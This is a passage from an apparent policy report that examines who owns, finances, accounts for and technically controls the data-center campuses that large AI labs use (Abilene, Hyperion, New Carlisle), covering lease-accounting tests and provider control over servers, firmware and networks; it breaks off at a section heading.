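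Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google and sells them, shares the risk on chips that Anthropic leases. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a vehicle that bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the deal closed, called Broadcom's role residual-value support, a promise about what the chips will be worth later. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom is also ready to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its chip rent, at 9 percent interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash.

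### Hyperion: the tenant who is also landlord and manager

Meta trains frontier models too, and its Hyperion campus in Louisiana comes closest to ownership of all the arrangements here. Meta (2025) announced in October that it had put the project into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, which also invested in Abilene. The funds own 80 percent and Meta owns 20 percent. Each side pays its share of about $27 billion for the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, which would make Meta's part about $5.4 billion. Servers are not on that list, so Meta presumably supplies its own. Meta's annual report for 2025 still showed the 80-20 split, according to gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026).

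Meta rents the whole campus from the venture and manages its construction and, afterwards, the property. The first leases last four years, with options to extend, while leases on this scale normally run for at least ten, according to Bisnow. A four-year lease commitment would not by itself support this much borrowing, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain conditions hold, it pays the venture a sum that depends on the campus's value at the time, up to a cap.

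The guarantee lets Meta leave, and Meta may owe little if another company wants the campus. If nobody does, Meta pays for the fall in value up to the cap, and Blue Owl's funds and the bondholders absorb the rest. Meta can use the site and keep others out, and as manager it has considerable say in changes to it. Its one-fifth stake in the venture entitles it to a fifth of whatever is left at the end.

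The table orders the contracts by how many of an owner's powers they give the customer, from fewest to most. It shows the usual divisions, and a particular contract can differ on any of them. "Customer" means the lab, or the cloud company if one signs in the lab's place, as at Abilene.

| Form | Powers the customer holds | Construction risk | Vacancy risk | Obsolescence risk | Who loses if the customer can't pay |
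|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud agreement with short notice | Use | Provider | Provider, once the notice runs out | Provider | Provider |
| Take-or-pay | Use, with a firm claim on the capacity | Provider | Customer, for the term | Customer for the term, then provider | Provider |
| Build-to-suit lease | Use, exclude, alter within limits | Developer and its lenders | Customer, for the term | Customer for the term, then landlord | Landlord and its lenders |
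| Chip lease | Use, exclude, choose where the chips run | Customer, which needs a hall ready | Customer | Customer if the rent repays the full price, otherwise the vehicle or a guarantor | Vehicle, its lenders and any guarantor |
| Colocation | All five over the machines, use of the space | Landlord | Customer, for the term | Customer for machines, landlord for building | Landlord |
| Joint venture with tenant guarantee | Use and exclude, plus a share in the other three | Partners, by share | Customer while it stays, then partners, less the guarantee | The same | Partners and their lenders |

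### What the Stargate company owns

The company called Stargate has no place in any of these forms. Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* quotes a 2025 Financial Times report that it was incorporated that year and "has not invested in the site" at Abilene. It also has no obvious role there, since other companies hold the land, the buildings and the chips.

Descriptions of Stargate from the same period differ on who leads it. Bisnow named OpenAI and Oracle, with backing from the Japanese investment company SoftBank and others. Lockwood named OpenAI, SoftBank and MGX, an Emirati state fund. Neither list includes Crusoe, Blue Owl or Lancium, the companies that hold the land and buildings at Abilene.

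For a government, the name "Stargate" is a useful clue to whom the capacity is for but a poor guide to who controls the site. Siegler recounts that Oracle first meant to rent Abilene to xAI, which lost patience with the pace of construction, and that Microsoft then declined to take it on. Had either of them stayed, Crusoe could have built the same buildings for Oracle, and nobody would have called them Stargate. The developer of OpenAI's Wisconsin site is Vantage, so the owners also vary from one Stargate campus to the next.

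### When the lab leaves or stops paying

If OpenAI stopped paying for Abilene, Oracle would keep the chips and choose the next user, but it would still owe rent on the buildings. The Financial Times expected Oracle to spend about $40 billion on the chips. Repayment of JPMorgan's loans depends on Oracle's rent, so the bank would have no immediate reason to step in.

SpaceX is in an even simpler position because it has the buildings and runs the clusters, so it could reassign Anthropic's machines to Grok, Google or someone new.

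Hyperion's assets would be divided differently if the arrangement ended. Meta could take its servers, assuming it owns them, and the venture would be left with a very large empty building that has power and cooling. Blue Owl's funds, which own 80 percent of the venture, would then have the most to gain from finding a new tenant, which could be one of Meta's competitors.

The chip vehicles are the hard case because an investor that repossesses a rack of chips needs a hall, a great deal of electricity and a network before anyone can use it, and all three may belong to the company that has just stopped paying. If Anthropic defaulted under Anthropic Direct, the chips would return to the vehicle, and the building would stay with a landlord who had counted on 20 years of rent. The quickest remedy would be for one new lab to take both, but neither the vehicle nor the landlord could offer both alone.

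*What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares interest rates on this year's loans for AI equipment. CoreWeave, a cloud company, borrowed $8.5 billion at 7 percent against a contract with Meta, and with some exceptions the lenders have no claim on CoreWeave's other assets. SpaceX pays 8.28 percent on its own credit. Fermi, a developer, pays between 12.3 and 16.9 percent on loans secured by the turbines and other equipment they finance. The projects differ in other ways, but the rates suggest that lenders trust a rich customer's promise to pay much more than they trust equipment as collateral.

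Who uses the machines next would then depend on who ends up with them. Oracle, Amazon and SpaceX already sell computing and would have to deal with a new customer directly. A fund that took possession of several billion dollars' worth of chips might sell them in lots to the highest bidders, and the chips could then be in a different building or country from the lab that first used them.

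## What accounting rules say about who controls a leased cluster

Accountants already have written tests for who controls a rented cluster, because a company's accounts must separate the assets it controls from the services it buys. American companies follow ASC 842, the Financial Accounting Standards Board's lease standard, and companies in many other countries follow IFRS 16, from the International Accounting Standards Board. Both standards took effect for listed companies in 2019. Under both, a customer must include most of its leases on its balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes, but leaves service contracts off. Whether a lab's deal with a cloud company counts as a lease can therefore change the lab's reported debt by billions of dollars.

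### Lease or service

Under the American definition, set out in Deloitte's *3.2 Definition of a Lease*, a contract is or contains a lease if it gives the customer the right to control an identified asset for a period of time. The customer has that control if it can obtain substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset and can direct its use. IFRS 16 has the same definition in nearly the same words.

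The accountant first checks whether the contract identifies a particular asset. In Deloitte's *3.3 Identified Asset*, a contract for "Server ABC123" does, but a contract for any server of a given specification does not. A contract can also identify an asset without naming it. Deloitte's example is a health-care company that needs a server farm with special security features, from a supplier that has only one such farm. A contract for several hundred thousand linked Trainium2 chips might identify an asset in the same way, if Amazon had only one site where it could provide them.

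Part of a larger asset counts as an identified asset if it is physically distinct, like one floor of a building. A share of an asset's capacity counts only if it is nearly all of the capacity, and Deloitte generally draws the line at 90 percent. A customer with 93 percent of a pipeline's capacity has an identified asset, while a customer with 26 percent is buying a service. So it matters a great deal whether a campus has a single tenant. Anthropic, the only known user at New Carlisle, would probably clear 90 percent. OpenAI's share of a Fairwater site may well fall short, unless Microsoft has set aside whole buildings or halls for it.

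There is no identified asset if the supplier has a real right to swap it for another. According to Deloitte's *Differences Between ASC 842 and Previous Guidance Under ASC 840*, the right is real only if the supplier can make the swap in practice and would gain economically from it. The older American rules did not require an economic gain. An ordinary cloud provider meets both conditions, since it moves customers between machines whenever that helps it fill them. Oracle could hardly meet them at Abilene, because it would need another site with hundreds of megawatts of working chips, and moving OpenAI there would cost a lot for little return. The right to replace a broken server doesn't count as a right to swap the asset.

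The next step is to work out how much of the economic benefit from using the asset goes to the customer. Deloitte's *3.4 Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset* counts the asset's output, its by-products and anything else from its use that the customer could sell to a third party, but not the benefits of ownership, such as tax credits. A cluster's main output is computation, so a lab that takes all the capacity gets nearly all the benefit, whether it trains a model or sells answers to its users.

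A customer can take all of an asset's output and still not control it. Deloitte gives the example of a utility that agrees to buy all the electricity from a gas-fired plant. Under the older rules, this could be a lease if the utility paid the way a tenant would. Under ASC 842, the utility controls the plant only if it also has some say in how the plant runs, for example by deciding whether and when it generates electricity, and how much.

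Decisions about how and for what purpose an asset is used count toward control. Running and maintaining the asset usually does not, however essential it is, unless the contract or the asset's design has already fixed its use. RSM's *A guide to lease accounting* (2024) separately covers the two ways a customer can have control in that case: it operates the asset and the supplier can't change its instructions, or it designed the asset in a way that settled the use in advance.

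Both standards illustrate the difference with servers. In one example, a telecoms company installs servers at a customer's premises to provide a network service. The customer has bought a service because the telecoms company decides how the servers carry data and may reconfigure or replace them. In the other, the contract is a lease because the customer has one particular server for three years and decides what to store on it and how to fit it into its own operations, while the supplier only does repairs.

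A lab on a dedicated cluster looks more like the second customer. It decides which model to train, on which data, and when to switch the machines to inference. The provider's work of keeping the cluster healthy looks like operation and maintenance. On this reading, OpenAI at Abilene and Anthropic at New Carlisle are both tenants, whatever their contracts are called. The opposing argument is that the provider sets up the network and cloud software, chooses which servers to put into service, and promises a level of performance instead of particular machines. The contracts are private, and their details could support either reading. The two parties also apply the tests separately, so a lab could record a lease where its provider records a service.

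### Five tests for a near-purchase

ASC 842 then sorts leases into two classes. A finance lease is close to buying the asset with borrowed money, and an operating lease is closer to ordinary renting. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of these tests:

1. The customer owns the asset when the lease ends.
2. The customer has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
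3. The lease lasts for the major part of the asset's remaining economic life, which by custom means 75 percent or more.
4. The present value of the rent, plus any resale value that the customer guarantees, is substantially all of the asset's fair value, by custom 90 percent or more.
5. The asset is so specialised that the owner expects to have no other use for it when the lease ends.

The test for specialised assets comes closest to the idea of a campus built for one lab. An asset has no alternative use to its owner if the contract forbids one, or if finding one would mean a heavy loss, for example because the owner would have to rebuild the asset or sell it very cheaply. Another AI company counts as an alternative user, so a remote building with cooling and power for one design of server may not meet the test. At Abilene there have been several candidates. Oracle first meant to rent the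 site to xAI, and Microsoft is now moving in next door. While the shortage of computing lasts, an accountant can reasonably find that even a highly unusual building has an alternative use. In a glut, the same building might have no other taker, and its lease would then be a finance lease.

Under IFRS 16, customers no longer make this distinction and account for nearly all leases the way an American company accounts for a finance lease. Owners still make it, using a similar list without fixed percentages.

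### An illustration: one campus, two answers

Suppose that a cloud company rents both the building and the chips of a new campus. The figures here are invented. The chips have an economic life of six years, and the company takes them for five. The building should last 40 years, and the company takes it for 15, paying rent of 100 at the end of each year. The building has a fair value of 1,200, and the interest rate is 7 percent. The present value of the rent is then

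100 × (1 − 1.07⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.07 ≈ 911.

| | Chips | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Economic life | 6 years | 40 years |
| Lease term | 5 years | 15 years |
| Term as a share of life (customary limit 75%) | 83% | 37.5% |
| Present value of rent as a share of fair value (customary limit 90%) | Not needed | 911 ÷ 1,200 = 76% |
| Class, if no other test is met | Finance lease | Operating lease |

The company therefore treats the campus's chips almost as if it had bought them and the building as if it were only renting it. Both leases appear on its balance sheet, but the yearly costs differ. The building costs 100 a year as an operating lease. Under a finance lease, the company would instead record interest on the debt plus a fifteenth of the asset's value each year, or about 124 in the first year and 67 in the last. A company using IFRS 16 would report those declining amounts anyway.

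Small changes to the building's lease terms would change its classification. At an interest rate of about 4.4 percent, the present value of the rent would reach the limit of 90 percent of the building's fair value. At 7 percent, the company could reach that limit by guaranteeing that the building will still be worth about 467 after 15 years. The test counts the whole guarantee even if the company doesn't expect to pay any of it.

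The accountant must also decide whether the building and the computing equipment are separate leases. Deloitte's *4.2 Identify the Separate Lease Components* quotes the standard-setters' reasoning, which gives a data center as an example of a contract that bundles several assets. The assets are separate if the customer could benefit from each one on its own and neither depends heavily on the other. A building that can house another generation of chips meets this test. If its power and cooling suited only one rack design, the accountant might treat the whole campus as one lease and classify it by the life of its main asset. Servers and network gear make up about two-thirds of the cost in Epoch AI's breakdown, so the main asset would be the computing equipment, and the building would become part of a finance lease.

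How a lease is classified depends on the assumed life of the building as well as on the contract. In July 2026 Microsoft announced that it would depreciate its data centers and offices over 25 years instead of 15. A lease is customarily a finance lease if it covers at least 75 percent of the building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so it would become an operating lease if Microsoft uses the same life for classifying leases. Uniqus' *Building the AI Backbone* explains that the two lives can differ, because depreciation reflects a company's own plans for an asset, while the lease test uses the asset's economic life for any user. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, as saying that the change would make more of the company's future data-center leases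 operating leases. Microsoft counts finance leases as capital spending but not operating leases, so it cut its forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, from what the trade site BTW Media put at roughly $190 billion. It made this cut without cancelling any buildings or giving up any control over them.

### Control before the building exists

A customer can control a building before moving in. Deloitte's *11.3 Lessee's Involvement in Construction Before Lease Commencement (Build-to-Suit Arrangements)* explains that a customer who controls a building during construction must account for it as the "deemed owner". The customer records the construction costs on its books as they arise, even though the developer is paying them.

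The standard lists situations in which the customer controls a building during construction. It does so if it can take over the unfinished building at any time, for example by paying the developer, or if it owns both the land and the structure. It also does so if the developer is entitled to payment for the work done so far on a building it could not use for anyone else. The same is true if the customer owns the land, or leases it for nearly all of the building's life, and did not first lease it to the developer for a comparable time. Under the older rules, a tenant could be deemed the owner because it had paid for part of the construction. Deloitte notes that such payments no longer determine the outcome.

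None of these situations fits what is public about Abilene. Lancium owns the land, Crusoe's venture put up the buildings, and no source mentions a right for Oracle to take over the buildings during construction. Other companies also wanted the space. So Oracle probably didn't have to record the buildings on its books before the developer handed over the finished halls, even though Crusoe was building to Oracle's order and JPMorgan was lending against Oracle's promise to pay rent.

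Meta's Hyperion campus is harder to judge. Managing the construction, as Meta does there, isn't on the list. But Meta also moved the project into the venture that it now rents from, and a company that sells an asset and rents it back has to show that it gave up control. It can't do so if the new lease is a finance lease. Meta's first leases there last only four years, a small part of a building's life, which makes a finance lease less likely. Its guarantee of the campus's value makes one more likely, because the full guarantee counts towards the 90 percent limit.

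Selling chips and leasing them back is less likely to count as a sale, because a five-year lease takes up most of the chips' life. This fits the view of SpaceX's auditor that xAI's chip sale to Valor was a loan, so the chips stayed on the books of the company that used them.

### Whose books a vehicle belongs on

A company that owns few or none of the shares in a special-purpose vehicle holding chips or buildings may still have to consolidate it, which means adding all of the vehicle's assets and debts to its own. The American rules, in ASC 810, apply to a "variable interest entity", for example one with too little money from shareholders to finance itself without other support. A company must consolidate such an entity if it directs the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and also has to bear losses, or can receive gains, that might be significant.

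Under IFRS 10, the international standard on consolidation, a company consolidates any type of entity if the company has power over it, is exposed to changes in its returns and can use that power to affect those returns.

The accounting tests for consolidating a vehicle and for controlling a leased asset both require power and benefits, but they set different thresholds for benefits. As Deloitte explains, a lease customer needs substantially all the benefits of using the asset, while a company's share of a vehicle's gains or losses need only be potentially significant. A company can therefore have to consolidate a vehicle even if it bears only a modest part of the risk. Power is often the harder condition to meet. If two unrelated companies share the decisions that matter most, neither consolidates the vehicle under ASC 810.

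Meta does not consolidate the Hyperion venture. It has enough at stake, with a fifth of the equity, the rent and the guarantee, so the case for leaving the venture off its books has to be that Meta lacks power over the decisions that matter most to the venture's results. Meta manages both the construction and the property, but its partners own 80 percent, and the campus's long-run value may depend most on who rents it after Meta. Reasonable accountants could disagree about which decisions matter most.

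The vehicle that bought Google chips for Anthropic divides risk and control among more parties. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's lease payments in such deals pay off the lenders, and Broadcom or Google agrees to absorb part of the losses if the payments stop. Broadcom therefore carries risk without deciding how the chips are used. Anthropic decides that, but its choice of workload has little effect on the vehicle's finances once the rent is fixed. Who must consolidate the vehicle depends largely on who may sell or re-let the chips after a default or at the end of the lease. If the investors hold that right, perhaps no AI company or chip supplier has to consolidate it.

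Forkast, a news site, reports that Anthropic's chip-lease vehicles have $71 billion of "off-balance-sheet" debt, a figure that seems to include a second deal of $36 billion that was still preliminary. The vehicles' loans do stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, but because the leases run for five years, Anthropic has to record its own obligation to pay rent once it can use the chips.

### What the companies have reported

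Much of the building boom is missing from balance sheets because, as Sean (2026) explains in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, a lease starts for accounting purposes on the day the landlord makes the asset available. A company that signs in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029 has no lease to record until 2029. Until then, it discloses the total future payments in a note, without discounting them to present value. Sean calculates that such commitments at Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle total about $1.3 trillion.

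| Company | Leases signed but not started | Date | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329.1 billion | 30 June 2026 | $92.7 billion, June 2025 |
| Anthropic | about $321.4 billion | 30 June 2026 | about $50.2 billion, December 2025 |
| Oracle | $288 billion | 31 August 2026 | $248 billion, November 2025 |

BTW Media reported Microsoft's figure, and Global Data Center Hub took Anthropic's from Anthropic's share prospectus. Oracle's latest figure comes from EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

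Oracle, the tenant at Abilene, has large lease commitments that are not yet on its balance sheet. TechRadar quotes its filing for 30 November 2025, which put leases that had not yet started at $248 billion, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. On the same date, Oracle's balance sheet showed $16.3 billion of long-term operating lease liabilities. Only the smaller figure is discounted for interest, so the true gap is narrower than it looks, but still very wide. Chips that Oracle buys appear on the balance sheet much sooner. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports capital spending of $55.7 billion for the year to May 2026, up from $21.2 billion, mainly because of data centers.

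Oracle does not own all the chips in its clusters. It told investors in 2026 that some customers with large AI contracts pay in advance so that it can buy the chips, while others buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle. It later said the two arrangements together came to $75 billion, but did not give the split or name the customers. A lab that supplies its own chips does not need a lease to control them, although Oracle runs the machines.

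Oracle appears to regard its large AI contracts as services, or as mixtures in which the service is the larger part. It includes them in its "remaining performance obligations", revenue under contract but not yet recorded, which EconoTimes put at $664 billion at the end of August. That measure comes from ASC 606, the standard for revenue from customers, which normally excludes lease income. If the Abilene contract is among these AI contracts, Oracle accounts for itself as a tenant of Crusoe's venture and for OpenAI as a cloud customer.

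Finance leases made up about two-thirds of the lease debt on Microsoft's balance sheet in June 2025, at $46.2 billion compared with $22.9 billion for operating leases. That share should fall as leases start under the new 25-year assumption. The leases still to start, mostly for data centers, will begin between now and Microsoft's 2034 financial year.

According to Sean, Meta's leases that have not yet started grew by 27.5 percent in one quarter and will begin between late 2026 and 2036. They cover data centers, colocation space, and energy and network infrastructure.

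Until an AI lab files its own accounts, outsiders have to piece together its leases from its suppliers' accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its planned share sale, came out on 26 October. Anthropic's signed leases that had not yet started were nearly as large as Microsoft's, although its revenue was $16.3 billion for half a year and Microsoft's was more than $331 billion for a full year. Global Data Center Hub also reports that Anthropic had $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments in June, up from $54.6 billion six months earlier, and about $245 billion of further obligations from deals made or changed after June. It warns that the filing's measures overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

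A purchase commitment is normally a promise to buy goods or services, so the two lists suggest that Anthropic treats some of its computing as leased and some as a service. The totals don't show which list includes New Carlisle. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's accounts describe its Trainium deal with Anthropic, reported to be worth close to $100 billion, only as an "amended commercial arrangement". Smaller landlords can disclose more. In its July filing, TeraWulf, a data-center developer, recorded a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. Cape Fear Advisors lists this lease among Anthropic's arrangements.

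### Economic control and the power to stop a training run

A regulator could find much to like in these tests. Listed companies apply them to real contracts every quarter, outside auditors check the annual results, and executives who sign false accounts can go to prison. The results also don't depend on what a contract is called. A "cloud services agreement" can be a lease and a "sale" of chips can be a loan, as SpaceX's auditor decided. A government wants to know who decides what a cluster computes, and the requirement that the customer direct the use of the asset is fairly close to that. If a rule made companies declare every large cluster whose use they directed and whose output they took almost entirely, it would cover OpenAI at Abilene without any argument over whether OpenAI was renting, and it would also cover a lab that owned its machines.

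The 90 percent line would work less well at Fairwater, where a lab with 60 percent of the cluster would fall below it even if that share were larger than all of Abilene. The line makes sense for accounting because a customer with part of a pipeline seldom decides how the pipeline runs, but it makes less sense for AI, where the size of the training run matters more than the lab's share of the building.

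Companies also write contracts with the tests in mind, and the results can change for reasons unrelated to the machines. Microsoft, for example, changed the class of future leases by changing an estimate. A lease of 12 months or less can stay off the balance sheet, so a lab with a huge cluster on a short lease could report less than one with a small cluster on a long lease. The published figures are also company-wide totals. BTW Media points out that Microsoft's filing omits the locations, landlords and power of the sites behind its $329.1 billion. The company and its auditor have that detail, and a government would have to ask for it.

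The more basic objection is that accountants look for whoever gains or loses money from an asset and makes the decisions that affect those gains, so a power that matters a great deal for safety can be irrelevant to their analysis. Under both standards, a supplier's "protective rights" do not by themselves take control away from the customer. These are terms that protect the supplier's property or staff, or keep the supplier within the law, such as a limit on how the customer may use the machines. A clause that let Oracle halt an illegal training run would probably count as a protective right, so OpenAI could still be the party in control for accounting purposes even though Oracle could stop the run.

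If only the provider can end the contract early, ASC 842 still counts the time after it could have done so as part of the lease. The lease becomes shorter for accounting purposes only if both sides can leave without a significant penalty. SpaceX and Anthropic can each give 90 days' notice from 2027, so if their agreement contains a lease, the lease would probably end around then for accounting purposes. SpaceX's right to leave does not mean that it directs how the machines are used in the meantime. Under the older rules, controlling who entered the site could help a customer qualify as a tenant, but Deloitte explains that this control alone no longer decides the question.

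What the provider can learn about the customer's work has little effect on whether the contract counts as a lease. Deloitte mentions an unsettled debate over whether the data a machine collects about its own use, and the supplier's ability to log in remotely to make repairs, are economic benefits that the supplier keeps for itself. If they were valuable enough, the customer would no longer have substantially all the benefits, and the contract would not be a lease. Usage records from New Carlisle would be worth very little next to the computing that Anthropic buys there, so an accountant could ignore them, even if they showed the hour at which a training run began.

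## Who controls the hardware, firmware, network and software

The accounting tests do not cover who can start, alter or switch off a particular machine. That depends mostly on who controls the management plane, the systems that start, configure, update and shut down machines. Amazon and Oracle both call it the control plane. It is separate from the work the machines do, so a lab can have tens of thousands of servers to itself while another company decides whether they stay on.

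The contracts for the large campuses are mostly secret, so outsiders have to rely on the providers' technical documents, which describe a provider's whole cloud rather than individual sites. Applying them to Abilene or New Carlisle is an inference, though a reasonable one where the site runs on the provider's standard cloud.

### Seven layers, from the breakers to the weights

The building's operator decides who may enter and can cut power to a hall by opening its breakers. In a shared cloud and on bare metal, the operator is the provider or its landlord, and the customer normally never sees the machines. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict controls at both the perimeter and the building entrance. In colocation, the tenant usually controls entry to its own hall or cage.

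Each server also contains a small second computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which keeps working while the main processors are off. An administrator can use it remotely to turn the server on or off, restart it or reinstall its software. The provider controls the BMC in both kinds of cloud. In colocation, the tenant owns the server and therefore controls its BMC, while the landlord controls only the circuit breakers.

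Firmware is the software stored inside components such as the BMC, the network cards and the AI chips. Anyone who can alter it may keep a hold on a server even after someone else reinstalls everything above it. The security firm Eclypsium demonstrated this in 2019 on a bare-metal cloud service, as David Carne recounts in a post he co-wrote on the security of Oracle's cloud. Eclypsium altered the BMC firmware on a rented server, handed the server back, and then received the same machine again with the alteration still in place. (The service was not Oracle's.)

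Customers of a shared cloud have no access to firmware, because they rent virtual machines. In colocation, the tenant controls the firmware, although component makers write most of it. On bare metal, whether the customer controls the firmware depends on the provider, and Amazon and Oracle have made opposite choices.

In a shared cloud, the provider's hypervisor runs above the firmware and divides a server into virtual machines. Bare-metal customers and colocation tenants control the operating system of the whole server.

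In both kinds of cloud, the provider runs the network switches and the link to the outside, and customers set rules for a virtual network on top of them. A colocation tenant normally brings its own switches and buys its outside link from a telecoms company.

The job scheduler is the software that decides which work runs on which machine. In a shared cloud, the provider schedules virtual machines onto physical servers, and the customer schedules work inside those virtual machines. On bare metal and in colocation, the customer's own scheduler makes nearly all the day-to-day decisions.

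The lab holds its code, passwords, encryption keys and model weights under all three arrangements. In a cloud, though, the files are usually on the provider's storage, so the provider can withhold or delete the weights even if encryption prevents it from reading them.

### Amazon keeps its controls on separate cards

In the first clouds, the provider's control software ran on the same processors as its customers' virtual machines. Carne explains that a customer who exploited a flaw in the hypervisor could reach other customers' machines or the provider's management plane. Amazon and Oracle responded by moving the control software onto separate hardware attached to each server.

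Amazon's version is called Nitro. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server as a main board that runs the customer's work and one or more Nitro cards, small computers with their own processors and firmware. One card, the Nitro Controller, is the only route between the server and the management plane. When AWS starts or ends a customer's use of a server, the command goes to the Controller, which checks that the sender has permission and logs the request. Other cards handle storage and network traffic.

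A chip on the main board extends the Controller's control to the processors there. The chip is wired to the reset pins of the processors and the BMC, and at start-up it holds them in reset until the Controller has checked their firmware. While the server runs, the chip prevents the main processors from rewriting firmware, which matters most on bare metal, where there is no hypervisor to stop them.

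AWS therefore gives up very little control when it rents out a bare-metal server. The customer has the whole machine and chooses its operating system, but all traffic to the outside network passes through the Nitro cards. AWS can end the rental, keep the server from starting, and cut it off from the network and storage. It can also replace the cards' firmware while the customer's programs are running, and says the effect on them is nearly imperceptible.

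AWS says that nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of a customer's machine, and that staff who maintain the servers must use a limited set of logged commands that give no access to customer data. According to conference slides from AWS (2026), its service terms include these limits, and the security firm NCC Group affirmed its claims after reviewing the design in 2023.

These limits restrict AWS's employees more than AWS itself. AWS writes and signs the firmware and can update it without interrupting anyone's work, so it could in principle remove a restriction in a later version. That would break AWS's own terms, but the customer might not notice.

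Amazon builds its modern Elastic Compute Cloud servers on Nitro, and Project Rainier is part of that service. Amazon therefore almost certainly has all these powers over the machines Anthropic uses in Indiana, whether or not they run a hypervisor.

### Oracle allows changes, then wipes the server

On Oracle's bare-metal servers, according to Carne, only the customer's code runs on the main processors, and the customer may reconfigure the hardware and change its firmware. Oracle considered preventing such changes, but customers had asked to configure network cards and storage drives themselves and to install firmware versions they had already tested with their programs. Oracle decided to let them, and to restore the firmware before the next customer arrives.

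Oracle restores a server's firmware using a device it calls the root of trust. The device starts before the server's other components, erases the storage of the baseboard management controller (BMC) by sending electrical signals directly to its pins, and loads a clean copy of the firmware. The BMC then does the same for the firmware that starts the main processors. The firmware on the network cards, drives and AI chips is replaced next. None of these steps relies on the firmware that the last customer left, so malicious code in it cannot block the process. If a wipe fails, Oracle keeps the server out of service until its security team has investigated.

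Oracle's control software runs on a second device, the cloud control computer, which customers cannot see or reach. Traffic to and from the server's network card passes through this device, which checks each packet and blocks any that break the rules. Oracle's management plane also controls when the server starts and can turn its power off and on.

According to Carne, Oracle designed its servers' power circuits to shut off the components regardless of the software or firmware on them. Even a customer who altered the BMC to ignore Oracle's commands should not be able to keep a server running.

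Servers on a shared cloud change customers often and are wiped each time. At a single-tenant campus, one customer may keep a server for years, so the wipe might run only when the server first arrives and when Oracle repairs or replaces it. In between, the lab could be using firmware that Oracle has never checked. The lab cannot change everything, because the root of trust also locks some of the hardware before the lab receives the server, though Carne does not list which parts. The post describes Oracle's cloud in general, and Oracle may have agreed something different for the Nvidia racks at Abilene.

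### Anthropic's programs on Amazon's chips

An AI chip runs small programs called kernels, which are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Each carries out one mathematical operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Many developers use ready-made kernels from libraries. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it was writing its own kernels to work directly with Amazon's Trainium chips, and that it was contributing to Neuron, Amazon's software for them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that Anthropic uses custom kernels for all its Trainium work and also has its own inference software.

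Anthropic also influences the hardware. Amazon said in April 2026 that the two companies' engineers were in touch almost daily about matters from low-level optimisation to the architecture of future chips.

Writing kernels gives Anthropic very fine control over what the chips compute. AWS's *Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)* documents the tool for this, which lets a programmer choose the individual instructions that a chip's cores run. The documentation calls it a "bare-metal language", meaning that it programs the chip directly, not that the customer has rented whole servers. Amazon offers the tool to any Trainium customer. It moved the tool out of beta in April and added a simulator that lets developers test kernels without a Trainium chip (AWS 2026). Writing kernels is therefore not a privilege special to Anthropic, although few other customers can have as much say in what Amazon builds next.

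Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's access goes deeper than choosing the instructions the chips execute. A company can choose every one of those instructions and still be unable to change the server's firmware, prevent an update or keep the power on, and when Amazon stops the server, any kernel running on it stops too.

The low-level work may even strengthen Amazon's position, since a kernel written for Trainium will not run on Nvidia's or Google's chips. Anthropic also buys computing from Google and Microsoft, so it presumably has kernels for other chips. Moving a lot of work at short notice would still be difficult, because Anthropic would need spare chips as well as the software.

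### Who runs the machines at Abilene

OpenAI's machines at Abilene are part of Oracle's cloud. In early 2025 DCD, a data-center news site, found Oracle advertising for a senior operations manager, three site leads, a physical security manager and at least 35 technicians. DCD concluded that Oracle appeared to run the site, although OpenAI had operational responsibility for Stargate as a whole. Crusoe operates the building, but the security manager job suggests that Oracle controls entry to the data halls inside it.

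OpenAI has more influence over the network. In a conventional network, the switches calculate routes among themselves and recalculate them when a connection fails. At Abilene, the sending server's network card chooses the route and spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths, while the switches follow a fixed table. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes this system, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which OpenAI developed with Microsoft and four chip companies. OpenAI uses it both at Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater clusters.

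Oracle's *Introduction* to its network design confirms that the network software at Abilene follows the MRC specification. It also says that Oracle lets "key customers" write their own network control software and network card firmware. It doesn't name them, but OpenAI is the obvious candidate.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, describes how they detect and handle network failures. The engineers run a small program on every server, and together these programs test every link in the network each millisecond. When a network port fails for good, the engineers bar the server from further work and report it for repair. During a training run on 75,000 chips, an automatic system detected that a switch had stopped passing on data and rebooted it. The switch was fully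 working again within two minutes, and the reboot did not affect the run.

It isn't clear whose system ordered the reboot. The paper combines experience from OpenAI's and Microsoft's clusters and has no author from Oracle, so the reboot may not have happened at Abilene. If OpenAI's software can also restart switches at Abilene, then OpenAI has some control over the network in Oracle's cloud, and the two companies share the cluster operator's work. Oracle would still control the servers' power and the management plane. OpenAI very probably runs its own job scheduler, and it holds the code and weights.

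OpenAI may want more control at later sites. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* that a $30 billion campus in Georgia is the first that OpenAI designed and led itself. A lab that leads a project can more easily insist on controlling the management plane, though designing the campus does not give it that control.

### Cutting the power

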